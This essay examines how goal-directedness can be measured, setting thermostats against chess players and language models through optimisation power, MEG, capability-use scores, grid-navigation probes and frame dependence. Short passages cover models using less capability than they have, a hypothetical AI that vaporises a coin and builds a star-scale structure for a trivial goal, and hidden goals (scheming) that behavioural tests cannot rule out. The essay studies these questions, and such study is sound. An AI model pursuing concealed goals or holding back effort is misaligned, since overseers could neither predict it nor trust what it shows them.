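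Another comment on the post gives a more extreme case, in which the task is to output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code are enough. Producing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song scores lower, because far more sequences qualify, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see the short program. Someone who had to try random sequences, and learned only whether each one was right, would find it harder than the song. His reply is a fair defence of the score as a measure of improbability, and it also explains why a simple device with a repetitive job can score so highly.

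The total makes more sense as a measure of evidence. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, enough tosses will make us almost certain that it is biased, but the bias stays slight. Similarly, a long record can make us confident that a temperature goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour without making the thermostat any more goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, so the total's growth is not a flaw in their measure. But it would be a mistake to read the total as how strongly the thermostat pursues warmth.

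Using a rate instead doesn't reliably put the thermostat near the bottom. Its MEG is 100% of the maximum because it never makes a mistake. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what its capabilities would allow, with 0 for random performance and 1 for full use of its capabilities, so a system can score 1 on a task that it doesn't solve perfectly. That is sensible if we want to separate willingness from ability. But a thermostat uses all of its very limited ability, so it would get the maximum score on this measure too.

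Nats per decision increase with the number of options, so a thermostat can outscore a perfect chess player. A thermostat with an on-off switch gets 0.69 nats per decision, and the chess player gets ln 30 ≈ 3.40. A thermostat that has 100 power levels and always picks the single best one gets ln 100 ≈ 4.61.

A score in bits per hour depends on how quickly the player moves. A two-hour game of perfect chess scores 98 bits an hour, far more than the thermostat's 4.32. If the same player makes the same moves by post, one a day, the rate falls to 0.20 bits an hour, which is lower than the thermostat's.

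### Choices that would rank it low

If someone chooses a measure because thermostats score low on it, we learn nothing new about thermostats from the low score. The choice is more convincing if there are good reasons for it that don't depend on how thermostats score.

The range of conditions a system can handle is a good measure by this standard. If the boiler breaks, a person who wants a warm room might light a fire, borrow a heater or call an engineer, while the thermostat keeps its contact closed and the room gets colder. This difference matters whatever we think of thermostats, because a goal that still explains behaviour when conditions change lets us predict what a system will do in situations we haven't seen.

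Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* treats the domain of an optimising system as one dimension of its strength. A system can be strong by other measures and still optimise only a few aspects of the world, and Dovetail hypothesises that people could safely build very powerful optimisers with this limitation. A thermostat scores very low on this dimension because it controls only one temperature, but so would a system that was superhumanly good at one narrow task. A low score is therefore good evidence that a system's reach is limited, but weak evidence that it isn't pursuing anything.

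We would also have to decide how to count conditions. The thermostat works with open windows, any number of guests, and every outdoor temperature down to the limit of its heater. It handles a great many conditions if each outdoor temperature counts separately, but very few if they all come under "heat loss". The second way of counting seems more natural, but a ranking of less familiar systems could depend on many such decisions.

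A related measure counts the different means a system uses. If the system reaches the same result by several routes, we have reason to think that the result explains its behaviour, because no single route does. An ordinary thermostat has only one switch, so it scores near the bottom. A chess player might too, since players can win only by moving pieces. We could count plans instead of kinds of action, but then we would need to say when two plans differ. Heating the room for ten minutes and heating it for eleven are presumably the same plan.

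The size of the outcome space also favours the chess player. There are 30⁴⁰ possible sequences of the player's moves, but only 40 possible temperatures for the room at the end of an hour. Letting the size of the space affect the score has some independent support, because optimisation power is meant to show how small a target a system hits, and a small space has no very small targets. But another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a case where this gives a poor result. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. The AI scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about a one in two chance of not landing heads anyway. Anyone who dismisses the thermostat because its task has few outcomes must therefore dismiss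 this AI too.

Scoring each system per episode gives the thermostat 4.32 bits for an hour and the chess player 196 bits for a game. Games have a natural beginning and end, so scoring per game is a reasonable way to compare two chess players. A heating system has no natural episode. If we choose a 180-day winter instead of an hour, the thermostat scores about 18,700 bits.

*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises Yudkowsky's view that, to speak of intelligence, we must divide optimisation power by the resources a system needs, or by the optimisation that went into the system beforehand. Otherwise a program that succeeds by trying everything would look as intelligent as one that finds the answer quickly. This reason clearly has nothing to do with thermostats, but dividing by resources can *raise* the thermostat's rank. If its electronics draw 0.1 watts, it gets about 43 bits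 per watt-hour, while a 200-watt computer that plays the perfect game in two hours gets about 0.5. The ranking also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If we include a heater that uses 1,000 watt-hours every hour, the thermostat's figure drops to about 0.004, far below the computer's.

A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* objects to this kind of division for a system's ultimate goal. It argues that something is a resource only if it could have been spent on another goal, so efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. If the thermostat's only goal is a warm room, it has no other goal to save fuel for.

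Some recent schemes put the thermostat at the bottom more directly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) grades systems on several features but first sets a minimum requirement for being an agent. The thermostat fails it because it only compares the temperature with its setpoint and doesn't weigh how much the situation matters. The requirement has a purpose beyond excluding thermostats, since the paper is about systems that judge for themselves when a situation calls for a decision. But this yes-or-no requirement, rather than the grading, excludes the thermostat.

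*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale of purpose from a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, on which level 0 means "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". The thermostat is purely reactive, but its dial represents a goal. Level 1 is for systems that can restate their goals but are unstable or easy to redirect. A thermostat with a display can show its setpoint, and anyone can redirect it by turning the dial, so it arguably belongs at level 1.

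### Dependence on a frame

So far the thermostat's rank has depended on the insulation, the list of goals, the length of an episode and whether the heater is part of the system. Abel and colleagues would expect this, because they think any verdict about agency depends on four commitments, which they call a *reference frame*. They use a thermostat as their example.

The first commitment is where to draw the system's boundary, which could enclose only the strip and dial or also the heater. The second is what counts as the source of the system's actions. Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. We could call falling something the wall does, but its source is the wrecking ball. For a thermostat, one person may trace the heating to the strip and another to whoever set the dial. The third commitment is which goals are meaningful, which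 determines whether the broken thermostat has one.

The fourth is which changes in behaviour count as adapting. If any change in output counts, the thermostat adapts every time it switches the heater. If only a change in its rule counts, it never adapts, because it always responds the same way to a given temperature. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They conclude that a thermostat may have agency in one frame and lack it in another, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

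The best reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h, the passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and any other figure for the same frame is wrong. *Wigner's Frame* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of quantum physics, likewise treats quantum states as relative to reference frames but not subjective. Similarly, 4.32 bits an hour is the correct figure for the thermostat, given the draughty house and the two-degree band.

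*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this approach to agency. Its definitions depend on explicit choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only when those choices match. This would rule out comparing an hour of heating with a whole game of chess, but we would still have to decide whether to match the two by hours, decisions or watt-hours, and that decision changes which one scores higher.

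Rajcic and Søgaard would probably say that the reply also leaves out the harder question of what counts as wanting something. They ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese. We could similarly ask whether a thermostat with a timer set to start the heating at six in the morning wants warmth at midnight. We can stipulate an answer in the frame, and the resulting score will be objective, but people who disagreed about the answer may then disagree about which frame to use.

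The analogy with velocity also raises a problem for the graded reply, because rankings by speed change with the frame too. Relative to the platform, the luggage on the train is moving at 100 km/h and the bench is still, but relative to the train, the bench is moving and the luggage is still. So a measure can be objective and still fail the order test. This rarely causes trouble with velocity, because our purpose usually determines which frame to use. Someone about to cross the tracks needs to know how fast the train is moving relative to the ground. Physics also has a rule for converting velocities between frames, whereas nobody can work out the thermostat's 33% in one frame from its 96% in another without going back to the record.

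"Thermostats score low" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "the bench is moving fast": both need a frame of reference, and a reason why that frame suits the purpose. A heating engineer can easily supply these when comparing two thermostats that regulate the temperature of the same house, but it is much harder to do so when comparing a thermostat with a mind.

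## Scores given to language models

Language models learn to continue text, but they can also act if a program carries out the commands they write. When a model does badly at a task, it may be unable to do better, or it may not be using the ability it has. This ambiguity is a problem for researchers who score the goal-directedness of language models, and it hardly arises with a working thermostat.

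### Ability and effort

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues try to separate these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. The score is

GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is what the model would achieve on average if it fully used its capabilities.

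The tasks involve stacking virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest one, the model is given three, four or five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm for a single reading and 0.3 cm for the average of nine.

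Everitt and colleagues estimate R_c by first asking the model only for the height of one block and recording its errors over many runs. A simulation then adds errors drawn from this record to the true heights in the tower task and builds a tower from the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of these towers is R_c.

An invented example shows how this score differs from plain performance. With four blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skills would let it reach 16.8 cm, but it works hastily and reaches only 16.35 cm. It beats the random average by 1.35 cm when it could have beaten it by 1.8 cm, so it scores 1.35 ÷ 1.8 = 0.75. A less skilled model that reaches 16.2 cm, the most its skills allow, scores 1 although its towers are lower.

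The other three tasks are harder. In one, the model is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal in height as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose and a 20% chance that an excerpt from Wikipedia interrupts it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro read each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but did not take them.

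Taking fewer readings can also be efficient. In another run, the same model read two short blocks once each and two tall ones four times each, then built the best possible tower. But the score depends on the towers, not the number of readings, and most models built worse towers than their measuring skills allowed.

The scores also did not simply reflect how well the models performed the task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to specification, but they did no better than the other models on the larger task that included this step, so they scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the larger task but still scored very high, because they made about as many when they did the steps separately.

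Declining performance over a long conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its capabilities allowed.

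The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar, with some exceptions, in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting trait of each model, though all the tests used blocks.

The main weakness is that R_c also depends on the model's behaviour. A model that could measure more carefully but takes only one reading per block in both the small task and the large one will appear to be bad at measuring, and it will score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness, and they point out that models measured more carefully in them. This shows that the models try harder on small tasks, but they may still be holding back, in which case R_c is too low and the score is too high.

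The best models also score close to the test's maximum. *GDM paper*, a discussion of the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%, and it calls the measure mostly saturated. Everitt and colleagues instead stress that most models fall short. Both descriptions fit the results, but saturation matters more for comparing newer models. The study also left out models that reason at length before they act, because these models often made up the environment's replies.

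*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an interim report by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), counts competence as part of goal-directedness instead of separating ability from effort, because a model that can't achieve a harmful goal is less dangerous. On this definition, the clumsy model with the low towers would score lower because it is clumsy. Both definitions are reasonable, but their scores can't go in the same table.

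### A useless key

Everitt and colleagues score a model only on the goal in its instructions, so an additional goal could go unnoticed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, includes a relevant experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to move through a grid towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

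The score was the share of moves that an optimal policy could have made. It averaged 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in mazes. On its own, the lower score in mazes could mean that the model pursued the goal less consistently there or that it found mazes harder to solve.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the starting point with the goal. These changes don't make a grid harder, but reflection would expose a system like the cleaning robot that reaches its charger by always turning right. They found no statistically significant change in the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on simple directional habits, though small effects could have gone undetected.

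They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal, so these detours made up roughly 2% of all moves.

In a third kind of grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model with no preference between the routes would do so in about half. Both routes are optimal, so this preference does not lower the score. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key than without it (76.0% against 74.3%), although the model reached the goal slightly less often.

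Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. We could call this a weak goal of collecting keys, or just a habit. Either way, a model can score almost perfectly on reaching the goal square while something else also influences its choices, and we see that influence only if someone puts a key in the grid.

### Reading a map from the activations

To find out why the model made mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. They trained one probe to predict whether a square contained the model's position, the goal, a wall or nothing, using the square's coordinates and activations from just before the model started reasoning.

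The probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. The resulting map often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the true goal. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. The first probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move.

Unlike a score for behaviour, these maps can help distinguish mistakes caused by a wrong map from moves that don't pursue the goal. If the model steps left when the goal is on the right, but its internal map has the goal on the left, the step was a sensible way to pursue the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the true grid were optimal in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

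The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Across all moves, 82.5% were optimal in the decoded maps and about 87% in the true grid, so the decoded maps fit the model's behaviour less well. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using only the most likely square for the model and the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate squares, the decoded maps fit better than the true grid. However, some improvement was inevitable, because every extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

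Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. From activations after reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations before reasoning, it got only 41.5%, but it was better at predicting five or more moves in a row, getting the first five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Making the probe larger didn't consistently improve its predictions, which counts against the possibility that it solved the maze itself instead of finding the model's plan.

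None of this shows that the model uses the map. With a thermostat, we can turn the dial and watch it work towards a new temperature. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This had no effect on the model's choices when they changed a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map. The choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid comes close to showing it a different grid.

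The map also can't show that the model has a goal. A model that only had to answer "Where is the goal square?" would need to represent that square too. If we assume the model is trying to reach the goal, the probes let us judge its moves by how it represented the grid.

### Reading goal-directedness itself

Xu and Rivera (2024) made an earlier, more direct attempt in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. The first gives every possible policy the same chance. The second draws a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for that function. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

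With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. If drawing reward functions produces a certain policy once in 100,000 draws, its score is about 10.5. A score of 1 is neutral. The score offers an answer to the claim that everything maximises something. Every policy is optimal for *some* reward function, but the score depends on how many. A stricter version considers only sparse reward functions, which reward very few situations and so tend to require looking further ahead.

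Realistic cases have too many reward functions to check them all, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the reward method, the score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

For language models, the researchers replaced reward functions with two kinds of further training. They trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with some copies learning from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and others from only one random token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations. On copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier still rated those that had learned from one token highest, followed by those that had learned from ten, and then from all of them.

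The classifier detects something that carries over between datasets, but this doesn't show that it detects goal-directedness. A model that learns from one token per text isn't planning how to reach that token. It also gets much less feedback, so the classifier may only be detecting how much the training changed the model. Rajcic and Søgaard add that this method, like the behavioural ones, can't distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it.

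Xu and Rivera also tested their classifiers on a simulated taxi game. They altered 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A good measure should have rated the altered policies lower, but the classifiers gave them about the same scores as before.

### What behaviour leaves open

Better behavioural tests would help, but there is a limit to what they can establish. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out this limit for a case that favours the observer. They assume that the AI maximises a utility the observer can see and has an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it. They ask what the observer can infer about the AI's behaviour in a new setting.

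Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed setting, A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%, so the AI prefers A. The new patients also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit all the observations. In one, A will help 80% of the new patients and B 20%. In the other, A will help 40% and B 80%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which model it has, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

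The problem arises because only 40% of the original patients had good blood pressure, and the records don't show how the others would respond if a drug improved theirs. In this example, an observer can be certain that the AI will choose A only if

P_A(good pressure, helped) + P_B(good pressure, not helped) > 1,

where P_A and P_B are shares of all patients under each treatment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If nearly everyone already had good blood pressure, and A helped nearly all of them and B almost none, the sum would be close to 2 and the choice would be predictable. Observing the AI in more settings also makes prediction easier. But if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer has no idea what, the observer can't rule out any choice.

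All this assumes the observer knows the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI has some other goal, and we assume nothing about how it relates to the one we can see, we cannot infer anything about its choices in new settings. This is the situation people fear with scheming. If we can assume the two goals usually agree, we can draw some weaker conclusions.

These results are worst-case because they allow any model of the world that fits the observations, however contrived, much as Shah's construction allows any utility function. An observer who considers simple models more likely can still make reasonable predictions. But those predictions depend on the observer's assumptions about simplicity as well as on the AI's behaviour, even if the AI scores high for goal-directedness in the observed setting.

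### Comparing the scores

Newer work has added more measures, but they have not converged. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, measures how far a model departs from its original objective over time. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) has models play the board game Risk and counts how often their written plans refer to the aim of winning. Gemini's plans did so 58.5% of the time, Claude's 3.1%, Kimi's 1.4% and GPT-5.1's 0.4%.

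Players gained 5.2 territories on average in turns when they mentioned the goal, compared with 4.1 in other turns. But Gemini made most of these references, so the difference may reflect how well Gemini plays rather than any benefit from mentioning the goal. A player can also pursue victory without writing about it.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes a single framework for everything from simple dynamical systems to language models, but it leaves the measuring to future research. We can still make rough comparisons. A language model that chooses the tallest pair from five blocks has found the best of ten possible pairs, so its optimisation power is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

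If one of the four moves in the mazes is right and the other three are equally wrong, choosing the right one 66.6% of the time gives the model an estimated MEG of about 0.38 nats per move.

| Measure | Language model | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its capabilities | Over 95% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100% |
| Share of optimal choices | 66.6% (GPT-OSS-20B in mazes) | 100% |
| Optimisation power | 3.32 bits (best of ten towers) | 4.32 bits (one hour) |
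| MEG per choice | 0.38 nats (GPT-OSS-20B in mazes) | 0.69 nats |
| Plans that mention the goal | 58.5% (Gemini playing Risk) | Writes no plans |

The thermostat scores highest in the first four rows, but that is no reason to think it more goal-directed than a language model, because the table compares its faultless performance of an easy task with other systems' performance of harder ones. Bits and nats give the scores a common unit, but they don't make navigating a maze comparable to heating a room.

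We could give a language model and a thermostat the same task by connecting the model to the heater and a thermometer. At best, the model would match the thermostat, which already makes every choice correctly. If the task were a game of Risk instead, the thermostat couldn't play.

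## Whether an ordering without a cut-off answers the objection

A thermostat outscores a language model on several published scales, but defenders of graded measures can hope for better ones. Even a scale that ranked a stone, a thermostat, a mouse and a person in the order everyone expects might not answer the triviality objection without a cut-off score for having a goal.

### Bald men and tall people

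A man with no hair is bald, and adding one hair to a bald man's head never seems to stop him being bald. If we repeat that step a hundred thousand times, it follows that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but hardly anyone concludes that "bald" is a useless word.

The low-bar objection often relies on a series of small steps, each from one gadget to a slightly more complicated one. But if no small improvement could turn something without a goal into something with one, people would have no goals either, because a long enough series of small improvements leads from a thermostat to a person. The lack of a sharp boundary therefore doesn't make the notion of a goal trivial.

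Comparisons can also be informative without a cut-off. If Ana is taller than Ben and their arms are in proportion, we know she can reach any shelf he can without deciding whether either of them is tall. "More goal-directed than" would be just as useful if every obstacle that stopped the more goal-directed system also stopped the other. But a delivery robot might cope with kerbs, closed doors and heavy traffic, while a mouse copes only with narrow gaps. The robot ranks higher by number of obstacles overcome, but a narrow gap would stop it and not the mouse. We can make the inference about Ana because height is a single quantity, whereas Lee and McShea found that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components.

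### Dennett's enriched thermostat

The best-known argument that thermostats and people lie on one scale is in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). In his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance. He jokingly grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something is too F or too G, and nothing inside it determines what F and G are.

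Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the control system could do. A system that looks for shivering people and orders heating fuel would be no use for regulating the speed of a train. Eventually we can't think of anywhere else it would work, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

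According to Dennett, there is "no magic moment" in this series at which the device starts to represent the world. A simple thermostat's representation just fits far more surroundings than ours does. But he thinks the difference is so great that we learn very little about the inside of a person by understanding the inside of a simple system.

The example improves on a bare appeal to baldness because it specifies what increases along the series, which is how tightly a system's internal states fit one particular environment. This also ranks the thermostat low for a reason independent of any wish to rank it low. However, the argument is more convincing for belief than for desire. The additions make it clearer *which* room the thermostat is keeping warm, but someone who doubted that the original device wanted anything could have the same doubt about a device that orders its own fuel.

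### What an ordering leaves open

An ordering has no zero, so it can't pass the zero test by itself. The finishing order of a race shows who came last, but the last runner may still have been fast. Likewise, everything in a ranking by goal-directedness may have a goal, including whatever ranks lowest.

Dennett faces this problem with the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the description gives us no predictive power. Gradualists can make this more precise with a scale that has a meaningful zero, such as MEG, on which a stone scores nothing. Such a scale fully answers the claim that everything has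 a goal, provided it also restricts goals tailored to fit the behaviour.

However, the reason for excluding the lectern should not be that *we* can predict it by other means. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone. Attributing beliefs and desires to us would not improve their predictions, so to them we might seem no different from lecterns. Dennett replies that they would be missing a real pattern. A Martian could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have affected the market in the same way. This suggests giving the lectern a zero because it has no variety of behaviours that lead to the same result, such as different ways of getting back into the room if someone wheels it out. That is a better reason because it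 doesn't depend on what anyone already knows.

A scale that gives zero to the right systems might still measure the wrong thing. Ranking systems by their number of moving parts would put the stone at the bottom, the thermostat a little above it and the mouse far above both, but it wouldn't measure goal-directedness. So producing the expected order isn't enough to answer the objection that a thermostat would count as having a goal.

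Gradualists can reply that thermometers once had the same problem. People first trusted them because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold, and later trusted the readings over those feelings. A scale of goal-directedness could likewise start from clear cases and later be used to correct some of our judgements. This is a reasonable hope, but people came to rely on thermometers because different thermometers agreed and because the readings revealed regularities, such as the steady temperature of boiling water. The measures of goal-directedness disagree on whether a thermostat ranks above a chess player.

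The third difficulty is that even a low score attributes some goal-directedness to a thermostat, which doesn't answer someone who thinks thermostats have no goals at all. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports a similar complaint about biology from James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. He says that the word "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk to each other about intentions, beliefs, freedom and deliberation, and that it isn't clear how to apply it where those concepts don't fit. On this view, a scale that runs from bacteria to people replaces the old concept with a new one. DiFrisco is talking about agency, though, and he treats the goal-directedness of organisms as a separate matter that natural selection explains.

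Gradualists can answer the objection by noting that graded words work in different ways. A towel with a few drops of water on it is slightly wet, but a man who is 1.5 metres tall isn't slightly tall, even though his height is well above zero. If "has a goal" works like "wet", a thermostat with a small positive score has a goal to a small degree, and the disagreement remains. If it works like "tall", gradualists can agree that the thermostat has no goal. The second option is better, but it requires at least a rough cut-off, because we call people tall only when they are tall enough for some purpose or by comparison with some group. A ranking doesn't supply that cut-off.

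### Two commuters

Finally, a difference in amount may fail to reflect a difference in kind. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, describe someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and exercise a utility of 5, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected utility of walking is

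0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3.

Suppose taking the bus is worth 0. The commuter then takes it whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. A second commuter never considers consequences and just follows the rule "take the bus if the forecast gives more than a 50% chance of rain". The two make the same choice every day, so any measure based only on their choices gives them the same score, even though only the first thinks about what would happen if she walked.

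The difference shows when the first commuter buys a waterproof bag for her books, which reduces the disutility of getting wet from 10 to 6. Walking in the rain now has a utility of −1. On a day with an 80% chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.2, so she walks. If the second commuter buys the same bag, he still takes the bus.

Gradualists can therefore reply that a good scale should test systems under many such changes. The difference in kind would then appear as a difference in amount, because a system without a model would need a separate rule for every case. Dennett makes the related point that adding ten per cent more inputs tends to make a system more complex by orders of magnitude. For example, a lookup table with 100 yes-or-no inputs needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and ten more inputs multiply that number by 1,024. Dennett concludes that brains must have some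 compact and extendable way of representing things. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system capable of long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model.

This reply is strong for systems that succeed across a wide range of conditions, but it doesn't help with narrow ones. AlphaGo's policy network, the example from Orseau and colleagues, is naturally described as having a goal, although it is entirely reactive. The words "in effect" in the proof also matter, because a network may contain information about what its actions would lead to without comparing several actions before it chooses one. So a very high score can be good evidence of a model but is weaker evidence of deliberation.

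### Authors who put a minimum back

Some authors avoid these difficulties by setting a minimum that something must meet to count as an agent. Each minimum excludes the thermostat, but it needs a justification besides that.

Adlam and colleagues require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably take the best one. They discuss the classification in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which orders agents by sophistication and puts the thermostat at the bottom as a "simple reflex agent". Their own concept matches a much higher category, in which an agent compares the expected utilities of its options. They say they are not trying to explain what makes a thermostat agent-like in a "broad and metaphorical sense".

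They chose this concept because they want to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, though they don't claim it is the only correct one. Their answer depends on the choice, because comparing several actions requires a separate copy of the model for each, and quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown states. They also cite experiments in which people felt most in control when they could choose between actions with different outcomes, but the conditions that make people feel like agents may differ from those that make them agents. The proof is the better justification, since it shows something about deliberating systems that needn't be true of simpler ones.

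Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, draw the line elsewhere. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system also has an internal state that depends on earlier inputs, but follows a fixed rule. In a Class III system the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

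R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t,
T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).

Here I is the input, R the output, T the rule that turns I into R, ε a random error, and G the way each output changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that being a Class III system is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

One argument for drawing the line at a changing rule is that behaviour can mislead us about what produces it, since the best poker player may lose through bad luck. This is a good reason to look inside a system, but it doesn't show that we should look for a changing rule. Another argument is that most people wouldn't want to call a thermostat a true agent. But gradualists want to explain that very intuition, so it can't settle where the line belongs.

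They also treat thermostats inconsistently. They list on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. McCarthy's thermostat, which leaves the heat as it is when the room is within a degree of the chosen temperature, has some memory, because at 20 °C it may be on or off depending on what happened earlier. In their simulation, the thermostat's switch follows a regular on-off cycle that doesn't depend on the input, so it behaves like a timer. These problems don't change their verdict, because neither class meets the minimum.

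In Kagan and colleagues' simulations, the system that meets this condition is an electronic component whose resistance depends on past voltages, with two extra variables that slowly adjust its sensitivity. One of these variables changes in proportion to the difference between a target value and the average of the component's internal state, so the component has a setpoint and a comparator. Kagan and colleagues don't claim that the component is an agent, and they say it doesn't even learn. But the condition admits this component while excluding thermostats, even though the component regulates itself much as a thermostat regulates a room.

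As with the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, it is hard to say when a rule has changed. If we count the component's two extra variables as part of its internal state, the whole device follows fixed equations and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues deny that agency depends on a frame of reference, because it would then not be an objective feature of a system, yet their own boundary depends on whether we count those variables as internal. They try to detect the change experimentally by measuring how strongly the output follows the input in successive windows of about four seconds. The component's response kept drifting, while an ordinary version's settled down. The two do differ, but only in how slowly their internal variables change.

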